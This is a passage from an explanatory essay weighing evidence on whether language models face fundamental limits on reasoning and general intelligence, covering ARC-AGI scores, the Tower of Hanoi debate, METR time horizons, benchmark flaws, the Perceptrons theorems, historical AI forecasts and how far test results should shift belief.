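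Even the limit on immediate answers is less severe than it sounds. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces a thousand swaps to one in ten rounds. In theory, a model with a hundred layers could handle very long lists this way, but trained models manage much less. *Think Fast* (2026) cites a January 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that recent models could link two or three facts without writing anything down. Naming the capital of the country where a certain author was born, for example, requires linking two. People also write down steps when a chain gets long.

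### Grids and games that the solver has not seen

This small puzzle resembles those in François Chollet's ARC, with numbers standing for colours and 0 for an empty square:

| | Input, row by row | Output, row by row |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 1 |
| Test | 0 0 6 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 7 | ? |

In the examples, every coloured square drops to the bottom of its column. In the test, 6 and 7 share a column, which never happens in the examples. Most people would rest the 6 on top of the 7 and answer 0 0 0 / 0 0 6 / 5 0 7, because they expect objects to stack. A solver that had learned only "move every colour to the bottom row" would try to put the 6 and the 7 in the same square.

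Chollet published the first version of the ARC test in 2019, and language models did badly on it for about five years. GPT-4o solved around 5 per cent of the puzzles in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 reached 76 per cent within the test's spending limit and 88 per cent with far more computing. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at 52 cents a puzzle. The second version, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules. At first, models that reason in writing scored below 10 per cent on it, but GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54 per cent by that December.

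The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The best model at release scored 0.5 per cent. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent.

On 3 September GPT-6 Astra received very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the benchmark's games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

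| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The model's weights were the same, so the difference came from how the harness handled memory. Compared with other practical barriers, that is an engineering problem that is easy to fix. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on notes would also struggle. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. On that view, the 62.7 per cent result shows a weakness in choosing what to remember, though this weakness matters much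 less when the model can keep its reasoning.

The harness explains only part of the improvement. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe similar changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with comparable settings, though on a different set of games. Astra's advantage over Sol is therefore large with either memory setup, but the widely repeated jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent reflects both a better model and a better harness.

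A score below 100 per cent also does not mean a model plays worse than a typical person. People can solve every game, but Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence against the claim that networks always need more experience than people to learn something new. However, Astra was learning within a game, and it had already been trained on far more text than any person could read.

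Astra's notes are also relevant to Gary Marcus's view that networks need explicit symbols. Astra recorded game rules in its own shorthand, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program that predicted where guards would move. Marcus may be right that symbols help, but Astra used these without anyone having to build them in.

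ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a move always has the same effect in the same situation.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The most disputed evidence for a limit on reasoning comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others onto it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2^n − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and twenty take more than a million.

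In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models that reason in writing to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi. They tried each puzzle size 25 times and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly always right with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The Apple researchers suggested that such models might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the results as further proof that language models cannot reason reliably beyond the kinds of cases in their training data.

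*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that long answers exceed the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. But at about ten tokens a move, the solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for twelve. Lawsen accepted that most models failed well before reaching the limit and suggested that they chose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 moves, an error that a choice to stop early would not explain.

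Lawsen's objection to a second puzzle, River Crossing, was correct. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted these attempts as failures. They later removed these cases and noted that models had mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

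Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared accepting them to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test step-by-step reasoning, but an able adult at work may use a computer, so a model that writes the program has still done the job. Lawsen later said he meant his paper as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, according to The Decoder.

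More careful reruns confirmed part of each side's case. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out output length as the cause of failure. It still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often got stuck in loops. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 fail at roughly seven to eight disks. In solvable versions of River Crossing, however, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

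### How small errors can look like a collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that models suddenly collapse on long, repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, because small errors accumulate. This is a simpler explanation than that the model has met a kind of problem it cannot handle. In their account, each use of attention is slightly inaccurate. Because the network repeatedly applies the same weights to similar symbols, the inaccuracies tend to add up instead of cancelling out, and the answer goes wrong when their total passes a threshold.

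Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the size of the errors, and q, which reflects how many kinds of wrong answer compete with the right one. If q = 2, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with a model that has the same small chance of a mistake at every step.

| Length of the task | Accuracy if errors add up | Accuracy if mistakes are independent |
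|---|---|---|
| 31 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 63 | 92% | 68% |
| 127 | 46% | 46% |
| 255 | 14% | 21% |

When errors add up, a model looks almost perfect on short tasks and then fails quickly as tasks get longer, even though it works the same way throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested a formula for this effect on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well in most cases, but it failed completely for one task, so it cannot explain every collapse.

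Better engineering can keep errors from accumulating over a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and chooses each move by voting among repeated answers. It solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. People had worked out how to divide the task, so the result shows that models can carry out a long plan reliably, but not that they can devise one.

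### Mathematics without an answer to copy

Mathematics is a harder test of whether networks can solve new problems, because nobody can memorise a proof that does not exist yet. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, approximates this with unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Problems in its hardest level, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of the same name scored 98 per cent. Epoch's own figure was 97.6 per cent on 43 problems, after correcting errors in 42 per cent of problems across the whole benchmark.

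OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some. Outsiders are therefore suspicious of OpenAI's scores, but the arrangement is unlikely to explain nearly perfect results on the whole set.

Open problems avoid this difficulty. Bigio and Sanders say that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had discussed since the 1970s. The conjecture is about networks of points and lines that stay connected when any one line is removed. It holds that one can always choose closed loops in such a network so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, since every edge borders two faces. A proof has to cover every such network, including those that can't be drawn as a solid.

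The claim comes from the company that made the model, and companies publicise successes more than failures. But if the proof is sound, the training data cannot have contained it. The proof would not refute Lucas and Penrose's argument about Gödel, but that argument would no longer give a practical reason to expect machines to fall short of mathematicians. Deutsch could still reply, as with AlphaEvolve, that people chose the problem.

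### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how well they do long tasks. It records how long skilled people take over each task, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

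GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in 2025, though METR calculated that figure before a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. An increase from three and a half minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings, or one every four to five months. If accumulating mistakes make failure almost certain on long tasks, as LeCun's argument suggests, horizons could have grown this much only if models became far more accurate or learned to correct themselves.

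METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few very long tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model often fails. The 16-hour ceiling therefore comes from the test and is not evidence for or against models having reached a limit.

A 16-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two days. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while much office work depends on knowing what a manager wants or what a customer said last month. If models completed multiweek software projects on their own, Sarma and colleagues would treat that as a reason to revise forecasts that place AGI far in the future.

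### What a benchmark score leaves open

Sceptics point to serious faults in some of the most popular tests. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real software problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a version with 500 problems that people have checked. By early 2026 the best models scored near 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith describe an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them, and some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

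Memorised solutions raise scores, while tests that reject correct work lower them. If 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems are faulty, that is 82 of the 500, so a model that solved every problem properly might score only about 84 per cent. Once leading models were near that figure, a lead of a few points was no longer good evidence that one model was better at programming than another.

Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a later test drawn partly from private code, when it was released. Comparable models were then scoring over 70 per cent on the older test. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also longer and harder, so contamination cannot explain the whole gap. Contamination is also difficult to measure. One research group tested for it by hiding a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions, and some models could guess the hidden answer, which is hard to do without having seen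 the question. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects all forms of contamination.

Landgrebe and Smith add an objection that would apply even to a perfect test. A benchmark is a fixed sample of problems, so a good score shows only that a model does well on similar problems, not how it will do after a distribution shift. They are right, and this matters most to a buyer whose problems differ from those in the test. But employers also judge people from limited samples, and usually find that someone who succeeds at many unfamiliar tasks will manage the next one. Results support that inference more strongly when the tasks are varied and new, so Astra's scores on unseen games are stronger evidence than any score on public software problems.

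Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with hidden, constantly renewed problems will show that machines cannot handle sequences of words or symbols absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, because models handle new conversations every day, and nearly every long one is a new sequence. If Landgrebe and Smith mean sequences less familiar than these, they need to specify how unfamiliar the sequences must be.

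Small changes in wording can still expose weaknesses in the newest models. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compares formal problems with versions worded as science. In the formal version, Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended answer every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 92 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 73 per cent. The scientific wording had a larger effect on the Claude models than on the GPT models. This is little evidence of which family is better, because models with nearly perfect scores have more room to drop, and the families also differ in training and in other ways. The results do show that a model can have the necessary skill and fail to apply it when the setting changes. This resembles the difficulty Dreyfus described of seeing what is essential in a problem, although wording often misleads people too.

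### Which predictions have held up

Some predictions about what machines could not do in principle have failed. Bar-Hillel said no imaginable program could use ordinary knowledge about the world to choose the right meaning of a word, and models now do this routinely. Descartes thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, but a single trained network can play unfamiliar games, write software and prove theorems. Fodor's dilemma about relevance was real for programs that examine facts one at a time, though it is much less serious for a network that can weigh thousands of words at once. The frame problem has not been solved in logic, but a model can usually predict that a blue box will still be blue after someone carries it to the kitchen, even though nobody wrote that rule.

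The mathematical limits still apply. A transformer that answers in one pass cannot follow every long chain of steps, no program can decide whether every other program halts, and no efficient method is known for NP-complete problems. None of this prevents a machine from doing what able adults do, because people have the same limits or can get around them with paper. Trained networks also still have no guarantee of performance under distribution shift, and the rewording results show that this matters in practice. Sutton's complaint is also still literally true. Astra learned within each game from the notes it kept, but its weights did not change, and nobody has shown that notes can replace years of experience in a job.

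Other claims were never precise enough to test. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, but no experiment can count those situations, and two people would also differ in a vast number of them. Claims about "genuine reasoning" are also imprecise. Shojaee and colleagues agreed with their critics on much of what the models did, but not on whether it was reasoning.

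Whether these systems count as general depends partly on the definition. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers even the first large language models general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does. Ben Goertzel, also an early AGI researcher, has used Astra and says that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Researchers can measure how much a system reads and how fast it works, but they can't test for a creative spark unless Goertzel specifies what one produces.

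## How much weight to give proofs, forecasts and expert opinion

No poll of researchers can overturn a valid proof, so a theorem seems to be the strongest possible evidence in this dispute. Mistakes usually arise when people restate what the theorem implies. In the best-known example, many readers drew a false conclusion from the correct main theorems of *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of single-layer networks.

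### A correct theorem and a wrong verdict

A perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), the task of detecting whether two inputs differ, because its weights would have to meet four conditions that contradict one another.

Two extra units solve it. Unit A outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and unit B outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. A final unit outputs 1 if A − B is more than 0.5.

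| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Minsky and Papert knew this. The machines they studied had a fixed first stage of detectors, each of which looked at a few points of a picture, and training could change only the weights on the detectors' outputs. They asked whether such a machine could tell if the number of black points was odd, a problem of which XOR is the smallest case. Take a picture with three points, and detectors that each look at two points at most:

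1. The machine answers "odd" when its weighted total is positive. Rearranging the points does not change how many are black, so the total must have the right sign for every rearrangement of a picture.
2. The average of these totals must then have the right sign too, and it depends only on k, the number of black points.
3. Because no detector looks at more than two points, the formula for this average contains no power of k higher than k².
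4. The average has to be negative for k = 0, positive for 1, negative for 2 and positive for 3, so it crosses zero three times. A formula with nothing higher than k² can cross zero only twice, so no weights work.

With n points, the same argument shows that at least one detector must take input from all n, which defeats the purpose of building a machine from small, local detectors.

The theorem does not cover networks with several trainable layers. For those, Minsky and Papert offered "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem. Many readers treated the judgment as part of the proof. Papert (1988) later wrote that people took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less". He also admitted that there was some hostility behind the work, because he and Minsky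 thought neural networks were diverting money and effort.

Theorems were only part of the reason researchers left neural networks. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran 1993) describes the training of multilayer networks as a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds up everything else. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and another at the research institute SRI had failed to solve this problem and were turning to other work before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. The lack of a training method was a real obstacle at the time, but theorems about single-layer machines could not establish whether anyone would later find one.

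### Questions to ask of a proof

A proof that would also rule out human brains either contains an error or proves less than its supporters think. People cannot tell at a glance whether a picture contains 60 or 61 dots; they have to count, which takes many steps. Similarly, the cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral patterns, one connected and one in two pieces, that people can distinguish only by tracing the lines. So the book's theorems limit what a system can do in one look, and a system that takes several looks can get past those limits, as a transformer gets past the limits of a single pass by writing down intermediate steps.

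This check also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because energy is conserved in every process they have measured, but general intelligence already exists in people. A critic can still argue that only living tissue can produce it, but needs evidence for that claim. Existing machines can be used for a similar check. Guerzhoy showed that the Ingenia argument would also rule out learning to classify photographs, which machines already do.

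A proof's weight also depends on how many cases it covers. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reply that an algorithm could still do better than any human in every situation a human would ever encounter. Edmonds's conclusion is true, but it hardly narrows down what machines will be able to do.

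Some proofs show only that a machine cannot be perfect. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the theorems descended from Gödel and Turing rule out "100%-guarantees" of security. This matters much more to someone defending a system against an attacker who will search for its one weakness than to someone asking whether a machine could do an accountant's job, since accountants make mistakes too. Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty impossibility results relevant to AI, several of which they mark as unproven or as proven only under strict assumptions. The impossibility of AGI is not among them, and the survey assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable.

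The most useful check on a proof about machine intelligence is to find the premise that only observation could establish. Mathematicians can prove a statement about formal systems or sets of functions, but applying it to people or machines requires evidence that they fit the description.

| Proven result | Premise needed for a barrier to AGI | Evidence about the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer networks cannot solve XOR | Nobody will find a good way to train more layers | False since backpropagation |
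| A consistent formal system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence | Mathematicians can always recognise such sentences as true | Mathematicians have trusted inconsistent systems |
| No fast method can learn from every source of examples | Human behaviour is one of the hard sources | Networks already learn much of it better than chance |
| All learners do equally well if every function is equally likely | Every function is equally likely in our world | Real data contain strong regularities |

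Armstrong and colleagues add that Lucas assumes a real program would behave like a perfect reasoner rather than a fallible person. They suggest replacing his conclusion with the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. So far, self-reference has not been a notable obstacle.

Optimism about scaling needs the same scrutiny, because it too rests on a premise that only observation can support, that lower prediction error will lead to human-level work. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing any forecast that extends a past trend by asking whether the trend would have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think the steady improvement of computer chips would have survived most such changes, provided that industrial civilisation continued. By this test, the relation between compute and error looks fairly robust, since it does not depend on who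 buys the chips. The growth in spending is more fragile, because a financial crisis could interrupt it, and a forecast that relies on both trends is only as reliable as the weaker one.

### Famous forecasts and forgotten ones

Early enthusiasts and their critics both left some memorable mistakes.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion 40 years later |
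| Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines would be able to do any work a person can do | No machine could by 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, people would have largely solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence | They had not |
| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No imaginable program would choose the right "pen" in his example | Language models do |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | A program that could beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence | Deep Blue could only play chess |
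| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text would learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year |

The enthusiasts were mostly wrong about dates. Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true thirty years late, so they underestimated the work but were right that a machine could do it. The critics more often went wrong by assuming that a task needed some ability machines lacked, when another method was enough. Hofstadter also overestimated what chess required, but unlike most critics, he expected that a machine that succeeded at it would be able to do everything else too.

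Armstrong and colleagues graded five famous predictions in more detail. One was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, in which John McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Armstrong and colleagues found it "wildly inaccurate", although it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time because its writers were leading experts. Dreyfus was an outsider to the field whose paper relied on philosophical arguments and comparisons with earlier work, according to *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of their analysis. They still judged his paper very prescient, and thought it might have improved research if he had been less antagonistic.

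In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions. Volunteers who later checked the list found it surprisingly accurate, but Kurzweil's own assessment of it was inaccurate, which is a reason to have other people check a forecaster's work. An earlier study by Armstrong and Sotala looked at forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI. It found no sign that the predictions were converging on a date, or that experts did better than anyone else.

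These cases give little support to a rule such as "trust the outsider". Armstrong and colleagues chose them because they were famous, and people become famous for bold claims that turn out spectacularly right or wrong. Even in a random sample, if three of five predictions came true, the forecasters' underlying success rate could plausibly be anything from about 15 to 95 per cent. Whether a prediction looks right also depends on when someone judges it. By 2014 Dreyfus looked right about the rule-based programs of his time, but some of what he thought digital computers would struggle with has since become routine.

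Selection bias especially makes the record of cautious sceptics look worse than it is. Someone who said in 1965 that machines would not be able to do all human work by 1985 was right, but hardly anyone quotes such people because nothing happened. One success can refute a claim that machines will *never* do something, but no passing date can confirm it. A list of resolved "never" claims will therefore contain only failures, even if most such claims are correct.

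Comparisons with other sciences are just as easy to choose selectively. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted by AI Impacts, noted in 2018 that physicists took 99 years to observe the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted, and he expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. An optimist could reply that a New York Times editorial suggested in October 1903 that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Neither example is a reason to think that AI will develop in a similar way. AI Impacts also list open-ended question answering among the tasks that critics cited as long unsolved, and language models now do it every day.

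### What researchers and forecasters expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). It included a survey of 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

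That result is evidence of widespread doubt, but it is less precise than a poll because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 36 per cent answered the questions on hype, for example, and the AAAI warns that this group may not be typical. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent would be about 130 people.

The question's wording is also ambiguous. A respondent might count a new way of training the same kind of network as a new approach, and so answer "very unlikely" while expecting AGI within ten years. The question covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. The question did not ask whether AGI was possible. The AAAI report's chapter on robots finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level abilities in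 the physical world.

Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 62 per cent estimated that symbolic techniques, such as logic and explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at human level. The survey therefore mainly supports the view that a theory or method is missing, and gives little support to the view that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. Researchers gave these answers before they had seen most of what models that reason at length can do.

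The Forecasting Research Institute asks for dates and probabilities from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a higher standard than matching an able adult.

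The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert put the chance at one in four by 2039 and one in two by 2050. Multiplying these by 80 per cent gives rough overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The panel's short-term forecasts already look too low. In April and May 2026 it predicted the length of the longest software task that any model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that figure keeps doubling every four to five months, it will reach between 9 and 12 hours by the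 end of December.

Forecasters had underestimated progress before. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in an earlier tournament had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute picked out this example as surprising, and a tournament with 172 questions will produce some surprises even among good forecasters. But forecasters underestimated progress on both mathematics and long tasks, which is a reason to expect somewhat faster gains on similar tests than the panel does. This is not necessarily a reason to expect AGI sooner, because AGI depends on much more.

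Average forecasts also don't show how much experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Sarma and colleagues report that describing the same machine differently in a survey question can shift the median forecast date by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the median moved between two large surveys held a year apart.

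The institute has had trouble with wording as well. An early question had panellists predict what share of the panel would later describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute first reported the answers as the chances of each outcome. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would therefore have been reported as seeing a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe the error and thank the institute for revising its report.

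### Who gains from which answer

Leaders of AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect AGI soon. Murphy and colleagues found that nearly all their panel's forecasts fell far short of such leaders' warnings. The leaders may know more because they see unreleased models, but outsiders cannot check this. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

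Critics of scaling have interests too. LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet run companies whose appeal to investors depends on scaling being insufficient, and Marcus has defended hybrid systems for decades. University researchers usually cannot afford to train the largest models, so if scale were enough, much of their work would lose importance. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of AAAI's report, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research. The respondents may well be right, but they also compete with the most heavily promoted projects for students and money.

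Large investments are weaker evidence of confidence than they seem. If success would return a hundred times the money, an investment with a 2 per cent chance of success would still double it on average. Someone can therefore spend billions on scaling while thinking it will probably fail.

Someone's stake in a question is a reason to discount their unsupported predictions, but a much weaker reason to reject an argument that others can check. Minsky and Papert wanted funding to go elsewhere, but their theorems were correct. Their unproved judgment about larger networks deserved more suspicion.

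### How far a test result should move someone

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a new result should change their minds. For example, a reader might be choosing between two explanations for why no machine has human-level intelligence: a theory is missing, or known methods would be enough and the remaining barrier is cost. All numbers in this example are invented.

The reader starts with a 60 per cent belief in the missing theory and 40 per cent in cost. Models using known methods then improve from 5 to 60 per cent in six months on a test made of unfamiliar problems. Before seeing the result, the reader had judged that such a gain had a 60 per cent chance of happening if cost was the barrier, and a 20 per cent chance if a theory was missing. The new belief in cost is

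(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 = 67 per cent

The gain was three times as likely under one explanation as under the other, so it tripled the odds of the first explanation. That still leaves a one in three chance that a theory is missing.

A second reader starts with the same beliefs but is certain that the test measures nothing relevant, perhaps because developers can train for it. This reader considers the gain equally likely under both explanations, say 50 per cent under each, and so doesn't change those beliefs. A third reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the test is invalid in this way, and so gives the second reader's estimates 80 per cent of the weight and the first reader's 20 per cent.

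| Reader's view of the test | Chance of the gain if cost is the barrier | Chance of the gain if a theory is missing | Belief in cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Probably invalid | 52% | 44% | 44% |
| Certainly invalid | 50% | 50% | 40% |

All three readers are reasoning correctly, but they disagree about the test, so more scores of the same kind will not bring the sceptics closer to the first reader. Many specialists also distrust tests. In the AAAI survey, 75 per cent of those who answered on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. But a reader who calls a test invalid only after models succeed at it has changed the estimates to protect a conclusion. Writing the estimates down beforehand helps to prevent this.

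The first reader can also err by counting the same evidence several times. Three independent gains that each triple the odds would raise the belief that cost is the obstacle from 40 to about 95 per cent. If all three came from one model whose developer had trained it on similar puzzles, they would share the same possible flaw, and together they might justify little more than a single tripling. The reader also has to check what produced each gain. A gain from a new training method rather than more compute may mean that a theory was missing and that someone has found part of it.
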